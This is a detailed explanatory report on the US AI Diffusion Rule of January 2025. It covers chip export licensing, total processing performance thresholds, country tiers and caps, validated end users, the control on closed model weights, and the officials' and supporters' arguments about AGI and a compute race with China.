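# The AI Diffusion Rule, Its Rescission, and the Turn to Exporting the American AI Stack

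## Chips, export licences and the ways of measuring an AI lead

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that put conditions on the sale of advanced artificial-intelligence chips to every country. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that most of them could buy. Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and that July it set out instead to have as much of the world as possible running on American chips, models and cloud services. In November 2026 it formally repealed most of the rule and, in the same document, put new limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies.

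Officials in both administrations wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but a country can be ahead in more than one way. Which way matters depends a good deal on how soon one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, and on whether one thinks its first owner could shut rivals out. This section starts with chips because they are physical goods that a government can stop at a border.

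### Why AI needs so many chips

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user types in. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that make some operations count for more than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, describes training in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule. An untrained model produces nonsense, so developers feed it huge quantities of data while an algorithm evaluates the outputs and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve.

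Most of this work is multiplication and addition, and specialised AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations at once. Even so, training a leading model takes a large cluster of them. According to BIS, leading developers increased the computing power, or compute, behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude over a decade, and it was still growing several-fold each year.

Running a trained model also requires chips. The model performs new calculations for every answer, so a company's stock of chips limits how many users it can serve. This stage, called inference, once looked secondary, but *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, argues that it has become central to training and improving models as well.

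Few companies can make such chips, and no country makes them alone. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, places American firms at the research and design end of the supply chain. The whole industry depends on a handful of suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for some production steps and materials. Nvidia, an American company, designs the H100, probably the best-known AI chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a process that the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists as 4N. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, dominate the market for that memory, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* from CSIS,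 another Washington think tank.

### How American law reaches a foreign factory

A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai can need an American licence even if it never enters the United States, because of the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, US export regulations cover a foreign-made product if its maker produced it directly from certain American technology or software, or if it came from a factory with essential equipment that is itself a product of such technology or software. Testing machines count as essential equipment.

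The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* set two conditions for American jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced computing chips. The chip must be of a listed kind and have the required link to American technology, and it must be going to a listed destination or buyer. Whether a shipment that meets both conditions needs a licence depends on separate lists and exceptions.

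In practice the ancestry condition is easy to meet. CSIS notes that Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make all of their chips, which is how the United States can restrict Korean memory sales to China. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal note on the 2022 controls, says more generally that every high-end chip in the world has some American connection. But this power lasts only as long as foreign chipmakers need American tools.

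### Licences, presumptions and exceptions

An export licence is the government's permission for a transaction. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. According to GAO, BIS must decide on the application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it.

BIS announces in advance how it will review licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a licence unless the applicant provides enough evidence to change that decision. When journalists write that Washington has "banned" a chip, they usually mean this policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds sufficient reason to refuse. Under a "case-by-case" policy, it weighs each application on its merits. BIS adopted this last policy for certain chip sales to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

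Some exports need no application because they fall under a licence exception, a standing permission to ship for any exporter who meets the published conditions. These conditions can be light or fairly demanding. Under one exception from 2023, an exporter selling certain chips to arms-embargoed countries must notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to hear whether the sale needs a licence after all.

A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance, so that exporters can supply it without a licence for each shipment. BIS extended this existing programme to data centres in October 2024. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant submits a list of its current and potential customers, its cybersecurity plan and its rules on staff access. It also agrees to inspections by American officials and reports to BIS twice a year. BIS expects the applicant's government to give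 the US government assurances about how the operator will use the technology.

The regulations sort countries into lettered groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, counted 22 of them. China is on the list, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that China includes Hong Kong for export purposes. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. BIS also keeps Groups D:1 and D:4 for national-security and missile-technology reasons, and they overlap with D:5.

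### Total processing performance

To control chips by power, regulators need a number for power. Since October 2023 BIS has used total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. Where the results still differ, BIS uses the highest.

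Glenn Lockwood's reference notes on supercomputing hardware list the H100's peak speed as 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,830. The 8-bit calculation gives the same result because the speed doubles and the bit length halves.

NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 for the same 16-bit speed, which would double the TPP to more than 31,600. The datasheet marks this figure with an asterisk because it applies only "with sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications when enough of the values are zero. BIS counts the speed without the shortcut.

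The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still falls under the strictest category if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. Without this second threshold, a designer could avoid the strictest category by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones and selling them as a set.

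TPP can be added up across chips, which makes it useful for setting caps. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's arithmetic but not its memory. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and the same processing performance. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay under the thresholds, yet IFP found it 20% faster than the H100 at inference, where memory often matters more than raw calculation. A count in TPP is therefore a decent guide to who can train large models but a poorer one to who can run them.

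### The controls before 2025

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would use export controls to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain key technologies, in GAO's summary, after long trying to stay a couple of generations ahead. The following month BIS began to require licences to export advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China, with a presumption of denial. It cited concerns about weapons design, military modernisation and mass surveillance. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with links to neighbouring chips that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS restricted these chips too by switching its measures to TPP and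 performance density. It extended the licence requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau and of approval for most buyers elsewhere. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in D:5 or Macau. Nvidia then brought out the H20. In October 2024 the data centre programme gave trusted operators in the licensed countries outside D:5 a quicker way to buy chips.

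At the end of 2024, an exporter needed a licence to send H100s to Shanghai, and would almost certainly not get one. The same was true of shipments to a Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces the licence requirement for such subsidiaries to November 2023. However, an exporter could send any number of H100s to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia without a licence.

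That company could then rent its chips over the internet to the one in Shanghai. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS also had not yet created its specific control on the weights of advanced AI models, which anyone who has them can copy and send abroad in moments.

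The subsidiary requirement was also hard to enforce, because nobody has to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) who is buying chips in places where ordinary buyers need no licence. In January 2025, BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in such places.

### What it means to be ahead

Being ahead of China in AI can mean having better frontier models, which are the most capable models that exist at a given time. This "model lead" can be measured as a gap in test scores or as the number of months the follower needs to match the leader.

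An AI lead can also mean having more compute. In principle, this lead is one country's total TPP divided by the other's, and IFP forecasts it in roughly this way. But it is hard to decide whose chips to count. An American company's data centre in the Gulf could count as American or foreign, depending on whether chips are counted by owner or by location, and BIS accepted in 2025 that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad.

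An AI lead can also mean an adoption lead, measured by the share of companies, governments and individual users worldwide who rely on a country's chips, cloud services and models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to this kind of lead when it commits the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

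These leads often go together, since compute helps to produce good models and good models attract users. But a country can be short of compute and still close much of the gap in models. DeepSeek, for example, used legally bought American chips to build models that IFP calls state-of-the-art. A single sale can also increase one lead while reducing another. If Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to a foreign cloud company, adoption of American technology rises, but the foreign company now has chips that an American developer might have used.

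How much that trade-off should worry Washington depends on AGI, which has varying definitions, some requiring only that a system can do most paid work. The more contested idea is decisive advantage, a lead in AI so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. AI that does AI research could create such a lead, because its owner would improve faster than everyone else and a head start of a few months would widen. Sudden military or cyber superiority could also create one.

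If AGI is near and its first owner gains a decisive advantage, the model lead and the compute lead matter most. Whoever has the best system and enough chips to run it at the decisive moment wins, and it matters little whose cloud services other countries use. If AI instead spreads over decades and through many countries, as steam power and electricity did, the adoption lead matters most. Rivals eventually get the technology, so the lasting gains go to the countries that use it widely and to the suppliers whose equipment everybody else has built on.

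The first of these conditionals holds only if both of its assumptions do. AGI could arrive in two years and still confer no decisive advantage if competitors copied it within months, and adoption would then matter a great deal. Compute keeps some of its value either way, because a country can't serve the world's users without chips to run the models on. The two pictures differ on who should get a chip that could go to either a developer at home or a customer abroad.

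## January 2025: how the AI Diffusion Rule worked

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a foreign customer's access to advanced chips depended on where it had its headquarters, how many chips it wanted and how well it could secure them. Until then, Washington had mostly restricted sales to China and a limited group of other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the government as now deciding who could import advanced chips, how many, where they could install them and under what security. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide for exporters, calls the rule arguably the most complex set of export controls and exceptions BIS had ever issued.

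### A licence for every destination

The Bureau of Industry and Security began by requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. It widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American tools came under American law wherever it was going.

The requirement covered the most tightly controlled category of chips, which includes the H100. The old rules still applied to weaker chips. Exporters could still send powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming graphics cards, to most of the world without a licence.

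Few exporters would have had to apply for a licence, because BIS attached exceptions and advance approvals to the requirement. It estimated that the whole scheme would bring in only about 800 extra filings. Which exceptions or approvals a customer could use depended first on the customer's country.

### The three tiers

BIS sorted the world into three groups, commonly called tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies. Ten of these were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier held the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where the old presumption of denial stayed in place. The middle tier held everyone else, including Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, but also Poland and Portugal,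 which belong to both the European Union and NATO.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country not allowed to have them. It also had to have an environment in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security interests the country shared with the United States. BIS did not publish scores or explain its decisions on individual countries.

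A company's tier depended on both its location and where its ultimate parent was headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany faced a presumption of denial. A Swiss company's data centre in Germany could not use the exception for allies, but BIS would presume approval of a licence application. The rule was less clear about top-tier companies operating in lower-tier countries. An application to supply an American company's data centre in Brazil fit two paragraphs of the rule, one presuming approval for companies from the top tier and one applying Brazil's cap. The White House summary suggests that the cap applied, at least to companies without advance approval.

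The same summary is nearly right that no restrictions applied to chip sales to the 18 allies. A buyer there could get chips without a licence under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, but it first had to sign a certificate. In it, the buyer promised not to pass the chips on to companies from outside the top tier, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models, unless BIS agreed. The exporter had to send BIS this certificate only if the buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

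Under a supplementary rule of 16 January 2025, the exception would cover certain chips only if BIS had approved or provisionally authorised their designers, according to Perkins Coie. Contract chipmakers depend on their customers to report truthfully what a design can do, so BIS wanted designers it could trust to do this.

A separate exception covered the supply chain. A private company outside the bottom tier could receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, for example to build them into servers, as long as it did not use them to train models and the finished products went to permitted customers. The exporter had to record how many chips entered and left each site. Chips shipped under this exception did not count toward any country's cap.

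### Small orders and the country cap

The easiest route for middle-tier customers was the small-order exception, officially License Exception Low Processing Performance. It covered up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under it, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

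BIS built in several safeguards against splitting a large order into small ones. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get more chips by ordering through subsidiaries. It counted shipments from all exporters together, and the chips could not pass through a distributor on their way to the buyer. The buyer certified that it was still under the limit, and the exporter sent BIS that certificate within 30 days of shipping. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, roughly 200 H100s, the exporter had to notify BIS beforehand. Much of this relied on the buyer telling the truth, since one exporter could not see what another had shipped.

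Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a country cap. BIS allowed every middle-tier country, including both India and Iceland, the same total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, roughly 50,000 H100s. It would presume approval until a country's licensed chips reached that total and refuse further applications afterwards.

Small orders did not count against a country's cap, according to the press release that accompanied the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Neither did chips that had arrived before 2025, and a chip that broke or left the country freed up its share of the cap. Chips below the control threshold, including Nvidia's H20, did not count either, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). IFP found the H20 faster than the H100 at inference, so this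 was a sizeable gap for anyone who wanted to run models rather than train them.

Because each country's allocation was fixed, companies had a reason to claim a share before they needed it. BIS therefore required a purchase order or similar contract with each application and would generally license only the quantity in that order. These licences would normally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS also planned to publish running totals so that buyers could see how much of a country's allocation remained.

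The United States could raise a country's cap by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said such an agreement would align the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. BIS included a list in the regulations for countries that had given these assurances, but the list was empty when it published the rule.

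### National and universal validated end users

The country cap applied only to advanced chips for buyers that BIS had not vetted. BIS said it wanted the cap to push those buyers towards the validated end user programme. The rule split the existing programme for data centres in two.

A company from any country outside the bottom tier could become a national validated end user. It needed separate approval for each country where it wanted to build, and the rule capped how much computing power it could hold in each. Measured in H100s, the cap was 40,000 in the first quarter of 2025. It rose by 20,000 a quarter to 120,000 in early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter to 320,000 at the start of 2027, where it stayed for the rest of the year. BIS set the caps to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

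None of these chips counted towards the country cap, and BIS could approve several companies in one country. Five approved operators in India could together have held 1.6 million H100s by 2027, more than thirty times India's ordinary allocation.

Such approvals could depend on diplomacy as well as on the company. The rule is inconsistent about whether the two governments must first reach an arrangement. One passage makes this a condition of national status, while another only allows the United States to seek assurances before granting it. In either case, BIS could revoke even a well-run company's status if either government ended such an arrangement.

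Universal status was for companies that had either their own headquarters or their ultimate parent's in the top tier. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. There was no fixed limit in TPP. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted how a company could spread its controlled AI computing power around the world:

- It could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.
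- It could place no more than 25% in all middle-tier countries together, so at least 75% had to stay in the top tier.
- An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

A company with a million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in Brazil and up to 250,000 in the middle tier as a whole. It would have had to build in at least four middle-tier countries to use the full 25%. The White House expected the 7% share to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. Even 100,000 chips is 7% of about 1.4 million, so that estimate could fit only the largest cloud companies.

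BIS committed to deciding complete applications for universal status within 30 days where appropriate. Once approved, a company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a data centre at a new location. Where one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

### An order for 60,000 H100s

At the end of 2024, an exporter could have sent 60,000 H100s without a licence to a Malaysian-owned company for a data centre in Malaysia, which the rule put in its middle tier. The rule's limits for national validated end users are exact multiples of 15,825 TPP, which suggests that BIS started from round numbers of H100s and counted each one as 15,825 TPP. At that figure, 60,000 H100s come to 949.5 million TPP.

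The table shows how many H100s each route would have allowed. The last column gives the number for a hypothetical newer chip with twice the TPP.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s | Newer chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small-order exception, per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | 849 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,921 | 24,960 |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580 million | 99,842 | 49,921 |
| National validated end user, second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 million | 60,000 | 30,000 |
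| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 160,000 |

The company would need 35 years if it relied on small orders alone. The country cap is also too small, even if no other Malaysian buyer has used any of it. Adding three years of small orders brings the total to about 55,000 H100s, some 5,000 short. If Malaysia negotiated a doubled cap, the order would fit, but only about 40,000 H100s would remain for every other unvetted buyer in the country until the end of 2027.

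The remaining option was national validated end user status. Its limit was 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the rule. If the company had passed the vetting and met the security conditions, it could have kept expanding.

It could not apply for universal status because it and its owner are both headquartered in Malaysia, but it could rent from an American cloud company that had that status. The American company would need computing power equivalent to about 857,000 H100s worldwide for 60,000 H100s to be no more than 7% of its total.

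The ordinary country cap covers only 24,960 of the newer chips. Malaysia loses no computing power as measured by TPP, since each new chip has twice the TPP of an old one. But an order for 60,000 of the new chips comes to 1.9 billion TPP, which exceeds even the doubled cap. A national validated end user would have had to wait until the first quarter of 2026 to install them.

More importantly, if American developers buy each new generation of chips in the same numbers as the last, their computing power doubles while Malaysia's cap stays at 790 million TPP. BIS allowed for growth in the other routes. The limit for national validated end users rose eightfold from the start of 2025 to 2027, and the universal shares, being percentages, grew with the company. BIS promised to review the allocations every year, but until it changed them, a buyer who stayed outside the validated programme would fall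 further behind with each generation.

### The control on closed model weights

BIS created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models, because a company that can't buy the chips to train a leading model might try to obtain a finished one. The category covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. Perkins Coie estimated that this threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so no existing model was affected.

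The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a worked example of how to count the operations for a simple network:

training operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. Running one piece through the network takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes four more per weight. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.

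Later training, such as fine-tuning a finished model for a particular task, also counted toward the threshold. If more than 10% of the training used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate those data and, if the generating model was closed, the operations used to train it. Without this requirement, a developer could have stayed under the threshold by moving much of the computation into a separate model.

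BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's ability, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. This number is easy to calculate but gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. A fixed threshold doesn't account for more efficient training methods, which produce a better model from the same number of operations.

BIS exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, because it knew of none that had reached 10^26 operations and judged the best ones to be weaker than the best closed models. It also thought that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, since small companies could build on open models and independent researchers could study their safety. If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, that result was also exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations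 or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

Open models also moved the threshold for closed ones. The control did not apply to a closed model if its training had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used tests. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, another law firm's guide, describes this as letting the scale float upwards. If someone published an open model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

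This part of the rule did not distinguish between developers by nationality, so a Chinese developer that published a strong enough model would have loosened the American control on closed models. Developers could use government guidance to work out whether a model was exempt, or ask BIS to decide.

BIS required a licence to export the weights of models above the threshold to any country, and it presumed denial for any company from outside the top tier. An exception let companies from the top tier store the weights anywhere outside the bottom tier if the building met certain security conditions. An American developer could run its best model in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, but it would need a licence to give the weights to a Malaysian company. Customers in Malaysia could still use the model over the internet, because BIS put no new restrictions on that kind of access.

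BIS extended the control to models trained abroad through a new foreign direct product rule for weights. Under the rule, American law treated such a model as an American export if it had been trained on controlled chips that used American technology.

A foreign company's American subsidiary could rent chips from a cloud provider in the United States, train a model above the threshold there and send the weights to its parent. BIS addressed this with a "red flag", a warning sign in its guidance that obliges a business to ask questions. If a customer's parent had its headquarters outside the top tier, the provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation. BIS did not forbid the training itself, and the red flag did not apply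 to customers who rented chips for smaller projects.

### What an approved data centre had to do

Validated end users had to meet conditions set out in 19 numbered paragraphs, which AGORA's archive copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), reproduces in full. The first conditions required a company to have no ties to foreign military and intelligence bodies that BIS restricts, and to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from companies based in bottom-tier countries. The company also had to report most investments from those countries, but stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt if its shares traded mainly on an exchange in a top-tier country.

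Other conditions covered the building and its staff. The company had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for unclassified cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The core server area could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The company needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips. It could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a bottom-tier country, and it had to vet former employees of companies from those countries more closely.

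BIS also required each company to report twice a year how many chips it had, at which sites, and any it had lost, broken or sold. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. One method BIS suggested was to time a signal between the data centre and a secure server nearby, because the reply would come back too late if the chips had moved far away.

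The most consequential condition limited what the company could do with the chips. Without permission from BIS, a validated end user could not train a model above the 10^26 threshold outside the top tier, or train one anywhere for a company from outside the top tier. The Malaysian company could have built a cluster big enough to train such a model. Running at 40% of their theoretical peak speed, 60,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks, while the 1,700 available under the small-order exception would need nearly five years. Without permission, however, the company could have used the cluster only for training smaller models, limited fine-tuning or inference.

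It could also have kept renting capacity to foreign customers for inference, which the conditions expressly allowed. BIS would forbid this only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centres in the United States. The small-order exception had no specific condition on renting, so the rule reduced Chinese companies' access to rented chips in third countries but didn't end it.

A company had to store the weights of controlled models on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to copy the weights out within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow interface built for a defined purpose, such as answering users' questions. An intruder would then need a long time to copy out a whole model, giving the company a better chance of noticing.

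### When the rule was due to take effect

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before the Federal Register published it, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Shipments already on their way by then could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived by 16 June. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the security standards for buildings, cybersecurity and staff.

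The public could also comment until 15 May 2025, the same day companies were due to start complying, which left BIS little chance to revise the rule first. Companies never had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the requirements that were due to begin that day.

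## The case for the rule: a race decided by computing power

The Diffusion Rule went further than a measure against smuggling needed to. A Swiss company could pass the vetting, post guards around its data centre, submit to yearly audits and still hold only a fixed amount of computing power in each country. The argument for going that far is spread across officials' speeches and supporters' submissions. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

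1. The most capable AI models need the most computing power.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of that computing power, at least for now.
3. Very capable AI, perhaps AGI, may arrive within a few years.
4. A country that leads when it arrives could gain a large or lasting advantage.
5. Without limits, some chips sold to third countries will end up working for China, and companies will build some of the largest clusters abroad.

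The conclusion is that frontier training should stay in the United States and closely allied countries, and that exporters should have to account for advanced chips everywhere else. Few people defended every step of the argument. The two claims about very capable AI come from officials and companies speaking for themselves, not from the government's published reasons for the rule.

### The dangers BIS named

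The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opens the rule with an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. That office expected AI models to enable advanced military and intelligence applications, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. BIS says, for example, that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give instructions and troubleshooting help to people who otherwise lack the skill to make a chemical or biological weapon.

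This statement of risks does not mention AGI, and neither does the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release or the White House fact sheet. The closest they come is a remark by Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, that AI "will only grow more powerful".

All the dangers on BIS's list would exist without a race. A model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the tenth best. A rule aimed only at such models would set a level of ability and try to keep models above it from anyone likely to misuse them.

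The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly set limits that moved with the frontier instead. Its question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, describes the target as the unchecked spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". The caps for approved middle-tier operators stayed about a year behind the leading developers, so an operator could hold in 2027 roughly what a leading developer needed in 2026. Limits of this kind make more sense if the aim is to stay ahead, although a year's delay also gives governments time to prepare for a new danger.

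### What officials said about AGI

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, the first American strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. *Noteworthy* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pairs the memorandum with experts' comments. The speech that launched it, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), is more useful on AGI. Sullivan described a spectrum of expert opinion. Some experts thought AI capabilities would keep growing exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought progress had levelled off or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views, and said the government had to be ready for every scenario in between.

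By January 2025 he sounded more urgent. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports his warning that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed. It also reports that Biden's senior officials said privately that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning the AI race.

In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said he had treated the arrival of transformative AI within a couple of years as "a distinct possibility" and built policy on it, though he did not think it certain even by 2030. When the host, Nathan Labenz, pressed him on the purpose of chip controls, Sullivan said he wanted the United States to develop AGI first and thought that denying China high-end computing power would help.

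Ben Buchanan, a senior adviser on AI in the Biden White House, was more confident about the date. He thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an Understanding AI newsletter article on his March 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. The episode's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. is Coming", overstates what Sullivan, at least, believed. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came but objected to the certainty that it was close.

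These interviews show that people near the top of the administration took the possibility of early AGI seriously while it was preparing the rule. They are weaker evidence that the rule depended on that possibility, since both men gave them after leaving office and Sullivan described it as a contingency he had planned for.

Anthropic, an AI company, made the boldest statement about how long a lead would last. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) estimates that "powerful AI" could emerge in late 2026 or 2027, and asserts that the first nation to develop it will gain "a decisive strategic advantage". Anthropic defines powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. Anthropic describes the benefits and dangers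 of such systems at length but says little about why the first country to have them would stay ahead.

Sullivan did not go that far. He seems to have thought it much better to be ahead, but he told Labenz that he expected no end state in which one side simply wins and the other loses, and he wanted intense competition with guardrails. Axios's reporters likewise expected other countries to match any huge advance soon afterwards, by hacking and spying if necessary.

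### Why supporters put so much weight on chips

The Biden administration tried to protect the US lead in AI by controlling chips rather than researchers, data or software. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explains this choice in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), where he describes computing power as a strategic leverage point for shaping how AI spreads around the world. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Washington can use this leverage to push everyone who needs the chips to develop AI inside a system that it and a few allies monitor.

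That leverage is worth having only if computing power limits what a developer can build. Anthropic bases its view on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. It cites research finding that the computing power used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. It also quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that Chinese companies needed twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same results, and perhaps four times as much after accounting for their less efficient use of data.

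Anthropic expected the gap to widen. It cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that American developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021 and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow by two-thirds each year and more than quadruple in three years. Anthropic also argued that chips sold under the controls would stay at the current threshold while unrestricted chips improved, so that by 2027 a country using the older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model.

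DeepSeek itself was the obvious counterexample. A week after BIS announced the rule, the company released R1, a model that Rhodium Group judged comparable to OpenAI's o1 and that DeepSeek offered for roughly 4% of the price. Rhodium Group did not think this undermined the case for large clusters, because developers with more chips could copy DeepSeek's methods and use the savings to build something bigger.

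R1 and o1 also work through a problem step by step before answering, which takes computing power each time someone uses them. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation between Heim and the historian Chris Miller, gives the example of a model that takes ten seconds to reply instead of one, which keeps its chips from other users for ten times as long. Heim called this a new paradigm that did not replace the old one. If he was right, a country short of chips would struggle both to train a good model and to serve it to many people.

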